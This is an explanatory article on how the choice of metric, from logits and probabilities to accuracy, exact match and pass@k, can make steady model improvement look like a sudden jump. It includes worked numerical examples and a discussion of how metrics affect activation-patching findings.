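# How the choice of output metric creates or hides apparent thresholds in model behavior

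## How is a model's output turned into a score?

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers test a model by giving it tasks and using a rule, called a metric, to convert its outputs into numbers. They can apply many different metrics to the same outputs. The choice matters most when they compare models of different sizes, or one model before and after a change, because a steady improvement under one metric can look like a sudden jump under another and like no change under a third. Part of the debate about AI risk depends on whether abilities improve gradually or suddenly, since tests can give some warning of dangerous abilities that build up gradually but may give none of those that arrive all at once.

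The same model output can get different scores under different valid grading rules. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. One asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right option, A, is "via protein transporters called GLUT4". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the question and its four options, the probability that the model's next word is "A" is 20%, with 12% for "B", 3% for "C", 2% for "D", and 55% for "The", the start of a longer sentence. A grader who requires the most likely next word to be "A" gives the model 0. A grader who compares only the four letters gives it 1, because "A" is the most likely of them. A grader who reports A's share of the four letters' total probability gives it 0.54. If a grader draws answers at random from the model, a single answer is right 20% of the time, at least one of five is right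 67% of the time, and all five are right about 0.03% of the time.

Real models produce the same kind of disagreement. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that LLaMA, then the top model on the company's public ranking, scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' own paper. Staff ran three scoring programs on the same questions. The first compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, the second has the model write its answer, and the third compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. LLaMA-65B got 0.636, 0.637 and 0.488, respectively. Falcon-40B got 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527, so it was behind LLaMA-65B on the first two programs and ahead on the third. GPT-NeoX-20B scored barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing on the first two (0.262 and 0.256), but reached 0.333 on the third. The prompts also differed slightly, so scoring may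 not explain the whole gap. The first two programs nearly agree here, unlike in the glucose example, probably because every prompt began with five solved questions, which make a stray "The" unlikely.

### From logits to probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The vocabulary is the full list of tokens that a model has. At each step the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines as the raw prediction before normalisation. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

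p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A single logit therefore has an arbitrary baseline, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Only differences between logits carry meaning, and they determine the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities, p(i)/p(j) = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ).

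The probabilities for the glucose item are calculated from the logits below, and both sets of numbers are invented. The example uses only six tokens so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand, though a real vocabulary has many thousands.

| Token | Logit | Probability over the vocabulary | Probability over the four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 3.0 | 0.204 | 0.548 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.124 | 0.333 |
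| C | 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.074 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| The | 4.0 | 0.554 | – |
| It | 2.0 | 0.075 | – |

### What each scoring step discards

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, write the usual route to a multiple-choice score as a chain: log-probability, probability over the vocabulary, probability over the offered choices, right or wrong. (They also found that the link between the score and the computing power spent on training weakens along the way.)

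The log-probability of A is ln 0.204, or −1.59. It can range from minus infinity to 0, and its negative is the loss that training minimizes. It already leaves out how the other 80% of the probability is divided. Most of that could be on "The", which is harmless, or on "B", which is an error, and the log-probability of A would be the same.

Taking the exponential of the log-probability gives back the probability, 0.204. This step is reversible and never changes which of two models is ahead, but it makes very small values hard to tell apart on a plot. Log-probabilities of −14 and −10 are far apart, but as probabilities they are 0.0000008 and 0.00005, which both look like zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1.

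Next comes renormalisation, which divides A's probability by the total for the four letters:

p_choices(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)) = 0.204 / 0.371 ≈ 0.55

Renormalising discards the 0.371, the total probability of the answer letters, so the score no longer shows how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all. If the logit of "The" were 14 instead of 4, the model would open with a letter about once in 33,000 answers, but the renormalised score would still be 0.55. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small training runs predict large ones, includes total probability as a separate metric. Renormalising also makes the score depend heavily on the wrong options. If B's logit rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and A's stays the same, A's share drops from 0.55 to 0.35.

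The last step gives a score of 1 if A has the largest share and 0 otherwise, regardless of the margin. Raising A's logit from 2.49, just under B's, to 2.51 increases its share only from 0.422 to 0.426 but changes the score from 0 to 1. Raising it further, to 10 or 20, leaves the score at 1.

When the options are phrases instead of letters, each phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones regardless of whether they are correct. Evaluators correct for length, but not always in the same way. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) normalizes by the number of bytes in the correct answer when computing the loss, and by the number of characters when determining the model's choice.

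### The metrics and their formulas

In the table, p is the probability of the right answer, except in the last three rows, where it is the probability of success in one attempt. In the Brier score, pᵢ is the renormalised probability of choice i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the others.

| Metric | Formula for one item | Range | Glucose item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(right) − z(chosen wrong answer) | −∞ to ∞ | 0.5 (A against B) |
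| Log-odds | log(p / (1 − p)) | −∞ to ∞ | −1.36 over the vocabulary, 0.19 over the choices |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right choice has the highest probability, otherwise 0; then the mean over items | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Exact match | 1 if the whole written answer equals the target, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Brier score | Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² | 0 to 2, lower is better | 0.32 |
| pass@1 | p | 0 to 1 | 0.20 |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 0 to 1 | 0.68 for k = 5 |
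| pass^k | pᵏ | 0 to 1 | 0.0004 for k = 5 |

A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a model has to choose between two names to finish a sentence. The average logit difference is about 3.5, which makes the right name e^3.5, or roughly 33, times as likely as the wrong one. A logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing which wrong answer it refers to. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternatives; doing the same with the three alternatives in the glucose item gives 1.67 instead of 0.5. Some researchers also report a difference of probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does so on the grounds that it compares better across prompts.

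Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, and they equal the logit difference when there are only two possible tokens. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) shows that they preserve differences between predictions that are already nearly certain. When a prediction goes from 99% to 99.9999%, the probability rises by only about one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. But the odds rise from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1, and the log-odds from 4.6 to 13.8.

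Accuracy and exact match both score each item as either 0 or 1. Multiple-choice accuracy compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, which are fixed for a given prompt. Exact match requires a written answer, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that sampling one adds randomness. Exact match is also harsh on long answers, because a single wrong token reduces the score to 0. Averaged over a test, either score changes in steps of one divided by the number of items. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, treat that step as the test's resolution, the smallest success probability it can distinguish from zero. On 100 questions, a model that gets one in a thousand right will usually score 0.

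The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers. Uniform guessing among four options scores 0.75, which *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses as its baseline. If the correct answer, A, has a probability of 0.548, the score is 0.27 when the remaining probability is spread evenly and 0.41 when it is all on B. Since lower scores are better, a Brier score can improve without the right answer becoming more likely. For yes-or-no outcomes, many people use a version half as large, which runs from 0 to 1.

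The remaining metrics count successes over repeated attempts. pass@k asks for at least one success in k attempts and can only rise as k grows; pass^k asks for k out of k and can only fall. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run n attempts, count c successes, and ask what would happen on average if they picked k of the n at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are:

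pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran 200 attempts per programming problem and showed that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased answer. On one of their problems, a single attempt worked with probability 0.005, so 100 attempts have a 39% chance of producing a solution. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because a shop needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time.

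Both estimates assume that attempts do not affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If c is 0, the estimated pass@k and its estimated error are both 0 for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not establish a true probability of zero.

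A benchmark's pass@k is a mean over tasks, and the mean pass@1 is not enough to compute it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard, the same pass@1 would have meant a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others.

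### Where researchers use these metrics

Researchers who study models' internals use logits and probabilities because they want to detect small effects. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation from one model run into another and measure how much the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), for example, tracks the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Comparisons of model sizes use metrics from every stage, from logits to scored answers. Models trained only to predict text often cannot keep to a question-and-answer format, so their developers score log-probabilities, then switch to exact match once further training has made the model an assistant. Safety testers mostly set a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count successes to compute pass@1 and pass@k. They may have little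 choice, because companies that sell access to a closed model do not always reveal its log-probabilities.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI capabilities use "threshold" for three things, each of which can occur without the others: a bend in a plotted score, a sharp change in the model's underlying behaviour, and a cutoff set by a policy.

An apparent threshold is a sharp change in a score as models grow, train for longer or undergo some intervention. In the glucose item, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when A's logit passes 2.5, even if the logit rises steadily from 2 to 3.

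The continuous quantity underlying a score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, may also change sharply. If A's logit rose from 0 in one model to 5 in the next size up, every metric based on A's probability would show a large change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the jumps reported for language models come mainly from the metric. However, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that the scores of models trained on addition still fall into two separate clusters under a continuous metric, which is hard to explain by a cut-off.

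A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has decided that stronger safeguards are needed. A model's score need not change sharply at that level, and it can change sharply elsewhere. The choice of metric can still determine whether a model crosses the threshold, because someone has to express the policy as a number. Suppose a rule took effect when an agent could solve half the tasks in a test. The coding agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% would be below the threshold if the rule allowed one attempt per task and above it if the rule allowed five.

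## Why does one metric show a jump where another shows a slope?

The same coding agent falls below a 50% line with one attempt per task and clears it with five because of arithmetic. Similar arithmetic can make steady improvement appear as a jump in the score. Most metrics are steep over some range of ability and nearly flat elsewhere, so the score of a model that improves at a constant pace may rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The steep range depends on the metric.

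### Logit difference and probability

When a model has only two possible answers, the softmax formula depends only on the logit difference, d:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and 0.018 when the logit difference d is 4 or −4. A small gain in d therefore adds about fourteen times as much probability at the middle of the curve as at those two points. Suppose d rises by 2 from each model to the next, from −4 to 4. The probability of the right answer is then 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The two middle steps add 38 percentage points each and the outer two add 10 each, although the odds grow by the same factor at every step, e² or about 7.4.

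With more than two possible answers, the formula still holds if d is the log-odds of the right answer against all the others combined, rather than a logit difference, which compares it with only one other answer. If B's probability fell to zero in the glucose question, A's logit difference over B would be infinite, but A's probability over the whole vocabulary would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23, because "The" would still have most of the remaining probability.

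The better scale depends on the purpose. Logits suit a researcher comparing the effects of two changes inside a model, because the size of an effect then doesn't depend on how confident the model already was. A user relying on the answer cares about its probability, so a rise from 12% to 88% matters to that user even if the logits rose steadily.

### Answers that need many right steps

If an answer has L tokens, each is right with probability p, and the tokens are independent of one another, the probabilities multiply and the expected exact-match score is p to the power L. For a ten-token answer:

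| p (one token) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p¹⁰ (whole answer) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

For ten-token answers, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to the whole-answer score, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 80. The slope of the curve for an answer of L tokens is L × p^(L−1), which for L = 10 grows continuously from 0.02 at p = 0.5 to 9.1 at p = 0.99. The score passes one half at p = 0.5^(1/L), which is 0.933 for ten tokens and 0.993 for a hundred, so the same models seem to acquire an ability later when the answers are longer.

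The formula also connects exact match to the training loss. If the loss on each token is −log p, then p^L equals exp(−L × loss). Suppose the loss starts at 1 and halves every time a developer makes the model ten times larger. Six successive models then have losses of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031, and their exact-match scores on a ten-token answer are 0.00005, 0.007, 0.08, 0.29, 0.54 and 0.73. The first two models both score below 1%, although the loss halved between them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo based their explanation of emergent abilities on this calculation and tested it on arithmetic, though they acknowledge that real tokens are not independent.

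When token errors aren't independent, the size and direction of the formula's error depend on how the model fails. If errors cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than p^L predicts. For example, a model might misread one problem in ten, get every token of that answer wrong, and make no mistakes on the other nine. Its per-token accuracy and exact match would both be 0.90, but for ten-token answers the formula predicts an exact match of 0.35.

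Agents can fail together in the same way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used fixed rules to score thousands of missions in which one agent handed work to another. When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. If each copy failed on 20% of missions, both would succeed on 79% with that much overlap, compared with 64% if their failures were independent.

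Long answers can also be worse than the formula predicts, because accuracy per step may fall as a task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, the chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, and it fell further when they inserted errors. Models that reason before answering did not show this sensitivity to their own past mistakes.

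Lengthening a task can make even its first steps harder. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran the same problems at two lengths with two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. Measuring per-step accuracy p on short tasks and raising it to a higher power will therefore tend to overestimate accuracy on longer ones.

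The formula also assumes that one error ruins the result, which isn't true for agents that notice and repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with invented rates. An agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of causing irreversible failure. Without repairs, the agent has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 steps and a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, its chance of avoiding irreversible failure rises to about 60%. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess for a ten-digit sum, but a poor one for a programming task in which the agent can run its code and try again.

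### Cut-offs

On a single item, such as the glucose question, right-or-wrong scoring turns any steady rise into a jump. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect for a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. How fast the score rises affects only the model size at which the jump happens.

A benchmark's accuracy is the share of its items whose hidden scores are above the cut-off. How sharply that share rises depends on how much the scores vary across items. In the following table, the scores are normally distributed, and their average rises in equal steps from 2 below the cut-off to 2 above it.

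| Average score relative to the cut-off | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar items (standard deviation 0.25) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, varied items (standard deviation 1) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, very varied items (standard deviation 4) | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The cut-off and the average progress are the same in all three rows. A test made of near-identical items, such as sums of two four-digit numbers, is therefore more likely to show a jump than a broad exam like MMLU, even if both use right-or-wrong scoring.

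### Several attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so near p = 0 pass@10 rises ten times as fast as p, and then it levels off. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is p^k, the same formula as for getting every token right in a k-token answer, and it stays near zero until p is high.

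Setting each formula equal to one half gives the point at which a model crosses a 50% line:

pass@10: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

pass^10: p¹⁰ = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933

A model that succeeds on between 6.7% and 93.3% of single attempts scores above 50% on pass@10, which requires at least one success in ten attempts, and below 50% on pass^10, which requires ten successes. On the log-odds scale, the two metrics cross 50% at −2.6 and +2.6. If each new model gained 1 on that scale, a developer would announce that its models could do the task about five releases before it announced that they could do it dependably. With 100 attempts, the crossing points move out to 0.7% and 99.3%.

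Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the pass@k formula against real attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get chatbots to break their rules. The formula held on individual problems, but an average over problems of unequal difficulty follows a different curve.

Attempts at the same problem may still share conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that hidden variation in these conditions raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. Suppose a website that an agent needs is slow on half of all days, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time on those days and 80% of the time on the others. Its average success rate is 50%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would all succeed 0.1% of the time, but ten attempts on the same day would all succeed 5% of the time. The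 chance of at least one success falls from 99.9% to 95%.

### What zero successes can rule out

Running only a few trials creates another cut-off, because a model with a low success rate will often score zero. For example, six models might succeed 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the time. In ten trials each, the first four will probably have no successes (the individual chances are 99%, 97%, 90% and 74%). A chart would most likely show four zeros followed by a sudden rise, even though each model succeeds about three times as often as the one before.

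Zero successes do still put a limit on the true rate. If a model succeeds with probability p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | 26% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

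3/n is a good approximation for more than about 30 trials. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. By the same reasoning, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Standard error bars don't reveal this. They usually extend 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) on either side of the observed score s, so they have zero length when s is 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals fail on small tests and considers alternatives, including the exact method used for the bound above.

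Showing that a rate is very low takes many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, calculates that an auditor would have to test 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to conclude that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The paper also requires that the trials be independent, which they aren't if many derive from the same prompt, and that the auditor fix their number in advance instead of stopping when the results look good. Both conditions apply equally to tests of dangerous abilities.

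A test of many tasks also needs a wider margin, because a bound that holds 95% of the time for one task will fail for some task in a large collection. For M tasks with n trials each, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a simple, conservative bound of log(M/0.05)/n on the highest success rate among the tasks with no successes. For 50 tasks with 100 trials each, the bound is 6.9%, compared with 3% for a single task.

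### Scores stuck at the top or the bottom

Accuracy near 100% leaves little room to show improvement. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, and a test of 100 questions would often give both models a perfect score. Yet the better model makes a tenth as many errors. If accuracy per step stayed constant and neither model corrected itself, the better one would have a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake, compared with 69 steps for the weaker one. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the larger models scored almost the same on the first turn, but the bigger ones among them went many more turns without an error.

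Exact match stays at zero while a model learns to get most of a long answer right. Multiple-choice accuracy instead starts at the score from guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. When k is 4%, the score is 28%, only three points above chance, and a test needs about 800 questions before that gap exceeds the usual margin of error. A model's probabilities can also improve a lot without raising its accuracy. If the probability of the right option rises from 1% to 30% but a wrong option still has 40%, the question scores 0 both times.

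Mixing easy and hard items can also hide progress in the middle of the scale. Zhilin Zhao points out that a total may stay level while results on the easy items decline and those on the hard items improve. If four successive models score 90%, 75%, 60% and 60% on the easy half of a test, and 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% on the hard half, their totals are 50%, 50%, 50% and 70%. Judged by the totals, the last model looks like a sudden improvement, even though accuracy on the hard half rose at every step.

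### Smooth averages of sudden changes

Averaging can also hide real jumps. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and each goes from never solved to always solved at some model size, its switching point. The average score at any size is the share of tasks whose switching point lies at or below that size, so the shape of the curve depends only on how the switching points are distributed. If they are evenly spaced, the average climbs in a straight line, one point at a time, even though every task changed abruptly, and if they all coincide, the average jumps from 0 to 100.

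Psychologists knew about this problem long before language models existed. People and animals learning to sort objects by a rule may discover it suddenly but at different times, so the group's average rises gradually. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, William Estes warned that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) examined 25,280 people's records on cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements in each. Separate curves joined at transition points fitted the individual records significantly better than one smooth curve, even after a penalty for their extra complexity.

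*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that language models acquire separate skills one by one, with the most frequently useful ones first. The training loss is then roughly the combined frequency of the skills that a model still lacks. Suppose the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, .... The missing skills make up 11% of the total frequency for a model with the first 5 skills, 5.8% for one with 10, and 3.0% for one with 20. The loss falls smoothly, by about half whenever the number of skills doubles, even though each skill is either present or absent.

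The evidence from real models is mixed. In the same paper, the loss on some individual tokens falls abruptly as models grow, while the loss on others falls gradually, possibly because predicting those tokens depends on several skills. The paper also cautions that an abrupt change on one token could be noise, since there were no repeated training runs at each model size to check against.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes during training instead of across model sizes. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose losses fell at the same time. The groups matched digit positions. They then split each example's loss according to the directions in which the model's weights had moved. This also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss curves did not show.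 A smooth total loss is therefore weak evidence that a model learned everything gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, recommends tracking individual abilities at every saved stage of training, because most transitions are too small to show up in the total.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Charts of model performance usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step means ten times as many parameters or ten times as much computing power. This alone can make a straight line look like a sudden jump. For example, if a score is proportional to model size, models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 million parameters might score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. These points form a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the first three sit near the bottom and the last is far above them. Conversely, a score that gains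 25 points with every tenfold increase in size forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it seems to rise steeply at first and then level off.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), a study of models trained on an artificial language, finds this flat stretch and sudden rise on a logarithmic axis, fits two straight lines to it and takes the point where they meet as the transition. If a curve bends gradually, the location of that point depends partly on the axis. But a true break, such as a leap from 10% to 90% between two neighbouring points, appears on any horizontal scale.

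It is therefore useful to try several scales, as *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) does for a model that learns to fill in missing words. The model's learning might have looked sudden only because training took larger steps at that moment. To check, the paper plots progress against the number of steps, the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the total distance they travelled. The change is abrupt on all four scales, so unusually large steps do not explain it.

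The scale of the vertical axis also affects whether scores appear to jump. On a logarithmic axis, the ten-token scores of 0.001, 0.006, 0.03, 0.11, 0.35 and 0.90 rise steadily from the start, with slightly smaller steps towards the end. But a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so a weak model with no successes in 100 trials would be missing from the chart, and readers would not see the early progress.

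### One series of models on every metric

The table below shows scores for six invented models on a task with two possible answers. The logit difference rises by 2 from each model to the next. Exact match assumes an answer of ten independent tokens, each as likely to be right as the single answer, so the score equals pass^10. The last row gives the most likely number of successes in ten trials.

No metric reverses the order of the models, though several give ties, but the largest change occurs at different places depending on the metric. It falls between models 2 and 3 under pass@10, between 3 and 4 under probability, accuracy and the Brier score, and between 4 and 5 under exact match and pass^10. Log-probability changes most between models 1 and 2, and the logit difference has no largest step.

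| Metric | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference (log-odds) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Log-probability | −5.01 | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Probability (pass@1) | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
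| pass@10 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact match, ten tokens (pass^10) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Most likely successes in ten trials | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

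## How does the metric change what activation patching finds?

The same arithmetic applies when researchers study the parts of one model instead of comparing six models. Activation patching tests which internal components produce a given behaviour. It scores each component by how much it changes the output, so a metric that is steep in one range and flat in another can make an important component seem to have no effect, or make one of many contributors seem decisive.

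### Three runs of one model

A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda describe the experiment as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence, and the researchers save its activations, the numbers that its internal components produce.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a version with one change: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". The right ending is now "John".
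3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the model now shifts back towards "Mary", that component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. The researchers repeat the third run for each component they want to test. These are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

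Let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, if the metric is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, the effect is 2/6, or 0.33. When researchers use probability instead, the effect is the probability of "Mary" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

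Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. If the model needs both of two heads, restoring one alone has no effect, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, and breaking one alone has no effect. A component can therefore score zero under any metric because of the direction of the patch.

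### Probability against logit difference

Zhang and Nanda made what they believe was the first systematic comparison of these choices. One experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token, and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens.

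The last token had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. The first result suggests that the model's computation mostly happens in one place, and the second suggests that it is spread out. Corrupting the prompt with random noise instead of a different landmark changed the ratios to 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the choice of metric even changed whether the last token or the middle ones had more effect. Nobody knows the true ratio, so this experiment can't show which metric is better.

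The sentence about John and Mary is a better test because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small completes it. They found several kinds of attention head, including two "negative name movers" that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn, averaged its effect over 500 sentences, and counted the head as detected if that effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative heads when they measured logit difference, but missed head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) when they measured probability.

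The corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, and the effects of all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015. That leaves very little room:

cut-off for a negative head: 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

lowest effect any head could have: 0 − 0.03 = −0.03

effect of head 11.10: −0.022

A head that lowers the average probability would have to cut it tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.003, to be detected. Head 11.10 lowered it to about 0.008, a drop of almost three quarters, which was not enough. If we treat these averages as coming from one sentence, the head lowered the log-odds by about 1.3. A head that raised the log-odds by the same amount would have lifted the probability from 0.03 to 0.11, an increase of 0.08, which is well above the upper cut-off of 0.033. Whether a head of this strength was detected would therefore have depended on the sign of its effect.

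The probability metric misses fewer negative heads when the corrupted run leaves the right name more probable. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with random noise, the right name's average probability was 0.13, and the metric detected both negative heads. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average fell to 0.0005 and the metric detected neither, although logit difference still detected both.

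But the choice of which name to corrupt caused more error than the choice of metric. With swapped names, patching detected the same number of heads of every other kind whether the metric was probability or logit difference. With either metric, it missed two of the three ordinary name movers, which copy the right name to the output. Almost all the methods found all three once Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mentions of the names instead of the repeated one.

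### Why effects add up in logits

Heimersheim and Nanda attribute the advantage of logits to the structure of the transformer, the usual design for language models. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Apart from a rescaling step, this last computation is linear, so a head that adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" does so whether the other heads have left it at −5 or at 5. The same head's effect on the probability depends on that starting point. *Forbidden Facts* calculates that a token's logit must increase by 9.22 to raise its probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a barely visible change. Raising the probability from 1% to 99% takes about the same increase.

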